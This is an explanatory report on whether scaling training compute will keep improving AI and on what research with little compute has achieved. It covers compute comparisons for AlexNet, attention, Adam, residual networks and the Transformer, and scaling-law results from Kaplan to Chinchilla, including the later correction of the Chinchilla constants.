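# Whether scaling will keep improving AI, and what research with little compute can still achieve

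## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Scaling means training a system with more compute, more data and usually more parameters while keeping the method largely the same. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have grown this way. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, training compute for frontier models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Researchers disagree about how long this growth will keep improving AI, and about whether anyone without a giant data center can still contribute much.

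In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made two claims about these questions. The first is that more compute and data will keep improving AI without a stall, though something important will still be missing. The second is that researchers can find the ideas to fill that gap with far less compute than the largest training runs use. He made the first claim in a post on X, which The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) treated as a retreat from what he had said in an interview days earlier. The second comes from that interview, published as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, where he said more cautiously that it was "far from obvious" that research needs the largest amount of compute ever. People use both "stall" and "less compute" in several senses, and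 the evidence can support a claim in one sense and count against it in another.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers start with a neural network whose parameters are random numbers and feed it a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the hope is that the regularities the network absorbs will help it predict text it has not met. The arithmetic for one token grows with the number of parameters, so the compute for the whole stage is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Developers barely have to choose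 the data, and Sutskever told Patel that the answer to what to train on was "everything".

In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), developers give the pretrained model a problem, such as a math question or a broken program. The model works on it, sometimes for many thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. The training program then makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The data consist of problems with graders, and people have to decide which ones to build. Most of the compute goes into the model's own attempts. The model learns little from each long attempt, so RL can use a great deal of compute. RL can also keep improving a model for a long time. Microsoft AI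 (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, reports log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps, meaning that each equal rise in the score required multiplying the amount of training by the same factor.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and the only new data are what the user supplies. Inference compute depends on how many tokens the model produces, so it rises when a model reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, developers have had three places to use more compute, and "scaling" can refer to any of them.

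### Loss, benchmark scores and the ECI

Developers measure the success of pretraining by the model's loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", gives "like" 20% after "I really", and gives "chocolate" 2% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. Their average, 2.84, is the model's loss on the sentence. A better model might give the same words 10%, 25% and 4%, for a loss of 2.30. Developers average over a large text held out of the training data, and they call the result pretraining loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, about 17 for the weaker model and 10 for the better one. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average,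 as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because tokens to which it assigns a high probability take fewer bits to encode. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures, describes pretraining as this kind of compression. Greene measured how well three models of the open Qwen3 family compressed English news articles published a year after the models were released. The compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text. Not counting the size of the models themselves, the 0.6-billion-parameter model needed 0.80, the 4-billion model 0.66 and the 14-billion model 0.60. The articles were too new to be in the training data, so the larger models had not memorized them.

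Loss leaves out a lot about a model's abilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on the RL stage at all. It can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect later training in fixing bugs. Outsiders also cannot easily compare companies' figures because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the numbers vary with the test text and how it is split into tokens.

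A benchmark score is closer to what users care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share that the finished model gets right, so pretraining, RL and inference compute all feed into it. The trouble is that models soon get nearly everything right, typically within one to three years by Epoch AI's reckoning, and the benchmark then stops telling them apart. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles one that educational testers use when students have sat different exams. It fits a curve of this form to the results:

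expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, all the difficulties can be placed on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at a medium reasoning setting, at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores about 161 in Epoch AI's data. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ: the modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores, so ten points at one level need not represent the same amount of ability as ten points at another. The order of models on the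 ECI is therefore more reliable evidence than the exact rate at which scores rise.

### Three things "scaling stalls" can mean

The simplest way for scaling to stall is for its inputs to stop growing. Companies might run short of chips, electricity, money or text, and nobody would then find out whether more would have helped. A speaker in a talk from STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program, expected growth to slow for this reason. Companies had at first grown their training runs quickly by reassigning data centers they already owned, but then they had to build new ones. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years to build a data center that draws a gigawatt. The speaker still expected robust progress from improvements in other parts of the technology.

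A stall can also mean that each further increase in inputs improves a model less. In a mild form, this has always been true. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from compute, model size and data, already include diminishing returns. In Greene's test, 23 times as many parameters cut the bits per byte by a quarter. This is normal when scaling works as predicted, so it isn't a sign of trouble. Scaling would be in trouble if a large model did clearly worse than the curve fitted to smaller models had predicted. Someone who speaks of diminishing returns may only be describing the curve, while the audience thinks that models have stopped following it.

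Finally, loss might keep falling while useful abilities do not improve. Loss is averaged over every token, including names, spelling and boilerplate, so a model could in principle get better at predicting text without getting better at anything a user wants. In early models, both improved together. GPT-3 had a lower loss than GPT-2 and, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, its text was also plainly better. In November 2026, Raschka still found it fascinating how well loss tracks the performance people perceive. The link may be looser for a particular product. Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, published before the release of GPT-5, argued that scaling was working but that a bigger model might not make a better chatbot, because chat was running into limits of its own.

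OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 show why the choice of meaning matters. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models still became more capable over that period because OpenAI was improving them through RL and longer reasoning. Across the industry, according to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

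Even the flat loss curve does not show that returns had run out. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. If so, the input had stalled, and the curve is little evidence of how much further scaling would have lowered the loss. The commenter treats this as the default explanation without claiming certainty, and it fits later results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026.

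Sutskever's first claim is compatible with both a shortage of text and shrinking returns. He told Patel that the supply of pretraining data is "very clearly finite", and that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. To refute the claim, critics would have to show that developers had used much more compute and data, at whichever stage, without getting better systems.

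### Small compared with what

Sutskever supported his second claim with two historical examples. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, on two GPUs (the chips that do most AI training). The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that today's language models use, took no more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to roughly two of today's.

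That last comparison shows that the transformer used little compute by today's standards, but so did almost any old model. Training compute for the leading models has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020, by Epoch AI's figures, so even one of the largest runs of 2020 would look modest now, though nobody would call it the work of a small lab. This report therefore uses "small-compute research" to mean work whose deciding experiments used a small fraction of the compute of the largest training run of the same period.

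Only the comparison with contemporaries is relevant to whether a small group can compete now, because its rivals are also buying today's chips. Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar buys about 49% more AI chip performance, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold. A group with a fixed budget can therefore use more compute every year, but its compute relative to the frontier still shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 a year, or nearly 40 over three years.

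Sutskever does have an argument that depends on absolute amounts of compute. He told Patel that in the 1990s people had good ideas but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly, and that today's computers may be large enough to prove an idea without much more compute. If there is such a threshold, cheap hardware lets many groups reach it. But the large labs reach it too, and they can run far more of these tests. Also, the ideas known to need only a couple of modern GPUs have already been discovered. Undiscovered ones may need more compute, and the best evidence on this is what small groups have found recently while much larger rivals were also working.

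SSI is small only compared with its rivals. It had raised $3 billion, and Sutskever argued that its research budget is closer to theirs than the totals suggest, because they use much of their compute for inference. Patel countered with public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. Sutskever replied only that the larger companies split their training compute among many lines of work, and he gave no figure for how much each line receives.

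### Finding, proving and exploiting an idea

The compute an idea needs also depends on how far it is developed. Finding an idea means thinking of it and seeing a first sign that it works. Proving it takes a series of larger and larger training runs, until other researchers accept that the benefit persists at scale. Exploiting it means building the best system the idea allows, with a full-sized training run and enough chips to serve users. Different people can do each of these, with very different amounts of compute.

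Patel pressed Sutskever on this point. He said the transformer became the standard design as it held up at higher and higher levels of compute, not because of its first experiments. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with fifty ideas, would tell the next transformer from something brittle.

How hard that is depends on how an idea behaves as compute grows. Researchers describe a better method by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. If a method cuts the compute to a third at every scale, a small test is enough to reveal the gain. Some gains shrink as models grow, so a small test overstates them. Others, called scale-dependent improvements, grow with compute, so a small lab may measure almost no gain and drop the idea. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the possibility that some new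 algorithms emerge only at new scales. Even finding those would take a lot of compute. Davidson leaves open how much of progress is of this kind.

Sutskever accepts that much more compute helps anyone who wants to exploit an idea by building the very best system, especially while everyone is working within the same paradigm. But he thinks proving an idea takes less, and told Patel that SSI has enough compute to convince itself "and anyone else" that its approach is correct. The transformer's history casts some doubt on this second claim, since the runs that established the transformer were much larger than the ones that introduced it.

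## 2012 to 2017: advances made on a handful of GPUs

People who argue that good ideas need little compute usually point to five pieces of work: AlexNet (2012), neural attention for translation and the Adam optimizer (both 2014), residual networks (2015) and the Transformer (2017). AlexNet led much of the field to take up neural networks. The other four became standard parts of language models, in original or modified form. How well these cases support the argument depends on how much compute other researchers were using at the time.

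### AlexNet and ImageNet

In 2012 computers were bad at identifying what was in a photograph. Most competing programs looked for visual features that engineers had designed. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a convolutional network, AlexNet, to learn the features instead. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image, and each filter responds strongly wherever the image matches its pattern. As training adjusts the filters, early layers come to respond to edges and patches of color, and later layers combine those responses into more complex shapes. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, followed by three layers that turned their output into a probability for each of 1,000 labels.

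Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012. The Toronto group's contribution was largely to get a big one to train. They sped up learning by replacing negative values inside the network with zero, and they switched off random units during training so that the network could not just memorize the pictures. They split the model across two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming GPUs that sold for about $500 each. Training took five to six days, for ninety passes through 1.2 million photographs. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of several such networks. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

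Running one image through AlexNet takes about 1.4 billion operations. Training on that image takes roughly three times as many, because the program also has to work out how to change each parameter. The whole training run took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted trend lines to the training compute of 123 milestone systems. At the start of 2012, the trend lines are between 4 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, depending on whether the fit includes the unusually large models of later years. AlexNet used 5 to 12 times as much, which puts it at or near the top of its year.

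AlexNet was cheap to train, but it wasn't small for its time. It is nearly as good an example of scaling as of a clever idea. GPU memory and how long the team was willing to train it limited the network's size, and the three researchers expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results. They also depended on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that other researchers had spent years building with paid online workers, and a count of GPUs leaves out that labor.

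### Attention and Adam

The translation work of 2014 is a better example of small-compute research. Neural translation systems at the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers after each word. One network read the source sentence, and a second produced the translation from the first one's final list. That list had a fixed size and had to hold the whole sentence, so long sentences were translated less well.

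Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before their model writes each new word, it gives every source word a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

weight of word *j* = e^(score of *j*) / (sum of e^(score) over all source words)

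context = sum of (weight of *j* × numbers for *j*)

A small network, trained together with the rest of the model, computes the scores. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, it correctly matched *zone*, the first word of its translation, with "Area", skipping over the two adjectives. Researchers call this weighting attention.

The group trained the old design for 108 hours and the new one for 111, each on a single GPU of the same type. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, the old design got 17.8 and the new one 26.8. Training the new design for 252 hours raised its score to 28.5. That was still below the 33.3 of Moses, an established system without a neural network at its core, but on sentences with no words outside the model's vocabulary, the new design scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6. If the GPU ran at a third of its maximum speed, the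 longest run used about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen and the other two at the Université de Montréal. They used publicly funded Canadian computing and 348 million words from a public collection of translated text.

Adam took even less. It is an optimizer, the rule by which a training program changes a model's parameters. The basic rule, stochastic gradient descent, measures on a small batch of examples how the error would change with each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. The trouble is that one step size has to serve parameters with large, noisy gradients and parameters with small or rare ones. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient *g* and one of the gradient's square. With their default settings, each step is:

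*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

parameter ← parameter − 0.001 × *m* / √*v*

(A tiny constant prevents division by zero, and a correction makes up for both averages starting at zero.) Dividing by √*v* keeps a parameter from taking larger steps just because its gradients are large. If the gradients keep changing sign, *m* shrinks and the steps get shorter.

Kingma and Ba tested Adam on handwritten digits, movie reviews and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. An older optimizer called AdaGrad did well on the reviews but poorly on the photographs, while gradient descent with momentum did the reverse. Adam did about as well as the better of the two in each case. One of their CIFAR-10 runs needed less than 10¹⁵ FLOP, by the arithmetic used above for AlexNet, though they repeated runs over many settings. Kingma was at the University of Amsterdam and Ba at the University of Toronto,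 and they ran some of the experiments on the Dutch national computing infrastructure. They wrote that the paper would probably not have existed without Google DeepMind's support.

### Residual networks and the Transformer

After AlexNet, researchers improved image recognition by adding layers, until adding more made it worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network got 28.5% of ImageNet pictures wrong on its first guess, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network did worse even on the pictures it had trained on, so memorization was not the cause. A deeper network could always match a shallower one if its extra layers passed their input through unchanged, but training wasn't finding that solution.

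The group, at Microsoft Research, fixed this by adding the input of each block of layers to its output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

Here *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) is what the two or three layers in the block compute. If a block can't improve on its input, training only has to push *F* toward zero. Adding *x* needs no new parameters and almost no compute, and it cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. The group could then train a network with 152 layers. A combination of six of their networks had a five-guess error of 3.57% and won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

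At 18 layers, the same change reduced the error only from 27.94% to 27.88%. A lab that had tried it only on shallow networks might have dropped it. But the benefit depended on depth, and deep networks take little compute to train on tiny images. He and colleagues trained networks of more than 100 layers on CIFAR-10 with two GPUs and saw the same pattern. The full ImageNet run took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, over 20 times AlexNet's total, with up to 600,000 steps of 256 images at 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image. Even at Microsoft, the group chose a block design that needed less compute in order to limit training time.

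The Transformer combined these ideas. Attention had until then mostly been an addition to recurrent networks, which must finish one word before they start the next. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, so this wasted much of their power. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their design, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares a word's query with the keys of the other words to get scores, turns the scores into weights as Bahdanau and colleagues had done, and averages the values:

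Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into weights. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Each layer does this several times in parallel, then applies a small network to each word, with a residual connection around each step. None of this depends on word order, so the model also adds a signal for each word's position. During training, a GPU can process all the words of a sentence at once.

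Vaswani and colleagues trained the model with Adam on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Training took 12 hours for the base version and 3.5 days for the big one. On English-to-German translation, the big version scored 28.4 BLEU, 2 points better than any earlier system. The base version scored 27.3, which also beat every earlier system, and its training used less than a twentieth of the compute used to train the best of them. On English to French, several other systems beat the base version, but the big version set a record for a single model.

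All eight authors did the work at Google. They describe trying "countless model variants" and greatly improving their results by replacing their first codebase. A university group could probably have paid for the final run, but it would have had more trouble matching the engineering.

### How each run compared with the largest of its year

Epoch AI now maintains the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues began. The largest training runs of 2017 were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times any earlier one. For 2015, the comparison is the original AlphaGo, which Sevilla and colleagues treat as the start of a new line of large-scale models. These used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the ordinary trend, which had reached about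 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For 2014, a good reference point is VGG, an image network from the University of Oxford. Training its largest version took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on 19.6 billion multiply-adds per image and about 74 passes through ImageNet.

| Work | Training compute (FLOP) | A run at or near the top of the same year (FLOP) | Share of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | AlexNet itself | about all |
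| Attention for translation, 2014 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ (longest run) | VGG, 10¹⁹ | about 1/7 |
| Adam, 2014 | under 10¹⁵ (one CIFAR-10 run) | VGG, 10¹⁹ | under 1/10,000 |
| Residual network, 152 layers, 2015 | 10¹⁹ | AlphaGo, roughly 3 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²¹ | 1/30 to 1/300 |
| Transformer, big version, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | AlphaGo Zero, over 10²³ | under 1/4,000 |

These figures are rough. Sevilla and colleagues found that two methods of estimating the same model's compute can give results that differ by a factor of two. The Transformer's true total is probably lower than the estimate, because Vaswani and colleagues assumed that their GPUs ran at close to full speed.

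Residual networks look small only when compared with AlphaGo, which was far above the trend in compute. The 152-layer model used about as much compute as VGG, an image network from a year earlier. The Transformer's share also looks tiny partly because the comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games it played against itself, a very different use of compute from learning to translate. The big Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost exactly on the ordinary trend line for mid-2017. But its deciding runs were still small compared with those of its direct rivals, which are a fairer test. The strongest earlier English-to-French systems had used about 10²¹ FLOP, some 50 times as much as the big Transformer.

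Counting only the final run understates the project's compute, though. Vaswani and colleagues also report results for 18 variations on the base model. If each used as much compute as the base model, together they used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than twice the big model's total, and there were other variants too. Sutskever's limit of 64 GPUs, or eight such machines, would allow many of these experiments. Even with them included, the project used less than a thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

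The more serious problem is that a single GPU used to be much closer to the frontier. In 2014, the card that Bahdanau and colleagues used could have done all of VGG's training computation in about two and a half months. By January 2025, based on figures in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), a high-end graphics card would have needed about 45,000 years to match the largest training run. A one-GPU success from 2014 is therefore weak evidence about what one GPU can do now. Adam and the Transformer are better precedents because the gap was already in the thousands for both.

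### The cheap ideas that failed

People remember these five cases because they worked. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes a model if it improved on the best result on a recognized benchmark, drew more than 1,000 citations, was historically important or was widely used. An idea that failed in a two-GPU test meets none of these criteria. The histories would therefore look the same whether researchers had tried 100 ideas that needed little compute or 100,000 to get these five successes. A lab deciding whether to run such experiments would want to know the success rate.

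The papers that introduced successful methods also describe some of the less successful alternatives. Kingma and Ba compared Adam with the Sum-of-Functions Optimizer, which was 5 to 10 times slower per step and failed when they switched off random units during training. Highway networks, from the same year as residual networks, also let information skip layers, but through gates that could close. He and colleagues noted that highway networks had shown no gains beyond 100 layers. Before Łukasz Kaiser helped build the Transformer, he worked on the Extended Neural GPU, another attempt to get away from word-by-word processing. It never became a standard design, as the Transformer did, and it's hard to see how an outsider could have predicted which of the two would succeed.

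This objection gives no reason to think that large experiments succeed more often than small ones, because failed large experiments are missing from the record too. And one success is enough to show that a test using little compute can reveal an important idea, as the equal-time comparison of 2014 did.

The list may omit equally good ideas that were developed with little compute but never scaled up. The Transformer became famous after companies with far more compute built on it, and its lead over earlier networks grows with scale. To find out how often ideas from small-scale research work, someone would have to choose a set of them before knowing how they turned out and test every one at scale.

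## 2017 to 2022: performance found to follow power laws

The AlexNet paper suggested that bigger datasets and faster GPUs would improve its results, but it gave no formula for how much. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups found formulas accurate enough for planning very large training runs.

The formulas are power laws. If error follows a power law in the amount of data, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same fraction, whether the data grows from a million words to ten million or from a billion to ten billion. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent is the line's slope.

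### Straight lines in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained leading models in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They started with small subsets of the data, roughly doubled the subset each time, and searched for the best model size at each step. The image models had 89,000 to 121 million parameters, and the largest speech model had 193 million. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many GPUs.

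Error fell along a power law in every field, but at very different rates:

| Task | Fitted exponent | Effect of ten times the data on error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% lower |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% lower |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% lower |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% lower |
| Image classification (first guess) | −0.309 | 51% lower |

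Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, so all of these models improved more slowly with added data than theorists expected, and the language models improved slowest. Hestness and colleagues also expected the straight line to end at both extremes, because a model with too little data can only guess, and with enough data its error should reach a floor set by mislabeled examples and real randomness. None of their models on real tasks reached that floor.

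They also found that better methods moved the line down without making it steeper. Switching a character model to the Adam optimizer lowered its error by about 5% but barely changed the slope. If this is generally true, small labs benefit, because researchers can compare designs on small datasets and expect the best one to stay ahead on larger ones. But such improvements don't change how quickly the returns to data diminish. The group warned that a small test can still mislead, because a badly tuned model may do no better than guessing on a dataset that is large enough for a well-tuned one to learn from.

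### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, which makes a historical case for relying on compute (Sutton, 2019). He describes researchers repeatedly building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and eventually a general method that could use far more compute overtook them. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same path twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computing keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it win in the long run. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows.

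Sutton's argument is about which ideas to pursue, and it leaves plenty of room for new ones. The Transformer, a new design that made fuller use of GPUs, fits it well. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics site, argues against Sutton that the efficiency of scaling still depends on human insight, and that earlier designs did not become GPT-4 just by taking in more data. A reader replied in the comments that calling for better general learning methods doesn't refute Sutton. The reader is right, but this also means that Sutton's essay can't show how much future progress will come from compute and how much from new methods. Sutton also offers no numbers and chose the examples with hindsight.

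### Kaplan's laws and GPT-3

The numbers for language models came ten months later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. (Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI.) Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were plentiful:

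loss ∝ *N*^−0.076

loss ∝ *D*^−0.095

loss ∝ *C*^−0.050

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the training compute, assuming the developer uses it as efficiently as possible. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If a model starts with a loss of 3.0, successive tenfold increases in compute bring it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. The percentage improvement is steady, but the returns diminish because each step needs ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less (0.33, then 0.29, then 0.26).

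Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the line bending, but they expected it to. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models: with ten times the compute, about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Data would then grow so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows. They calculated this would happen at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws had to break down by then.

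OpenAI tested the forecast on much larger models with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest had over 100 times as many parameters as any model in Kaplan and colleagues' study. Loss stayed close to the power law as compute grew another hundredfold. Scores on most tasks also rose fairly smoothly with model size, including when GPT-3 had to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. But even the largest model scored poorly on some reading tests and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

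### How to split a fixed budget

Other developers also built bigger models without using much more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

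They analyzed the runs in three ways. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget can't absorb enough, and one that is too big sees too little text, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

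*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*E* is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted with certainty. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. *A* and *B* set the size of these extra losses, and *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

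To find the best split, a developer also needs to know what a model costs to train. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and training triples that, as it did for AlexNet, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

*C* = 6*ND*

With *C* fixed, choosing *N* also determines *D*, which must be *C*/(6*N*). Substituting this into the formula gives:

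*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*(6*N*/*C*)^*b*

As *N* grows, the middle term shrinks and the last one grows. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to *N* is zero, which happens when:

*aA*/*N*^*a* = *bB*/*D*^*b*

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for *N* and *D* gives:

*N* = *G*(*C*/6)^(*b*/(*a*+*b*))

*D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)^(*a*/(*a*+*b*))

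where *G* = (*aA*/*bB*)^(1/(*a*+*b*))

If *a* and *b* are equal, both exponents are one half, and ten times the compute should be used to train 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for parameters in three analyses, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated it at 0.73.

To test the result, the DeepMind group trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run. It predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 test collections. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it got 67.6% right, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

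The runs behind this correction were far smaller than the models it improved. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. At 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.2% of Gopher's compute, DeepMind trained one model with the 2.8 billion parameters its own analysis recommended and another with the 4.7 billion recommended by Kaplan and colleagues' analysis. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. Two fairly small runs were therefore enough to reveal a mistake in how the industry was training its largest models, but DeepMind needed more than 400 runs to map the trend and used a run as large as Gopher's to confirm the result.

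### A worked example, and a correction to the constants

For Chinchilla itself, *N* is 7 × 10¹⁰ and *D* is 1.4 × 10¹². With the published constants:

*A*/*N*^*a* = 406.4/4,868 = 0.083

*B*/*D*^*b* = 410.7/2,517 = 0.163

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With 100 times the compute and an equal split, the model would have 700 billion parameters and be trained on 14 trillion tokens. The penalties would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to 1.81. The total loss would be only 6% lower, but the part above the floor would fall by half.

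Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants were wrong. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs. The published formula fitted those points badly. It also implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two analyses gave about 20, the ratio they had used for Chinchilla. Its error margins were so narrow that achieving them would have required some 600,000 training runs.

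Part of the trouble was rounding: cutting *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13%. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped too early because the DeepMind group had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The group confirmed this. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. They change the example as follows:

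| | Published constants | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, *E* | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for model size, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for data, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |
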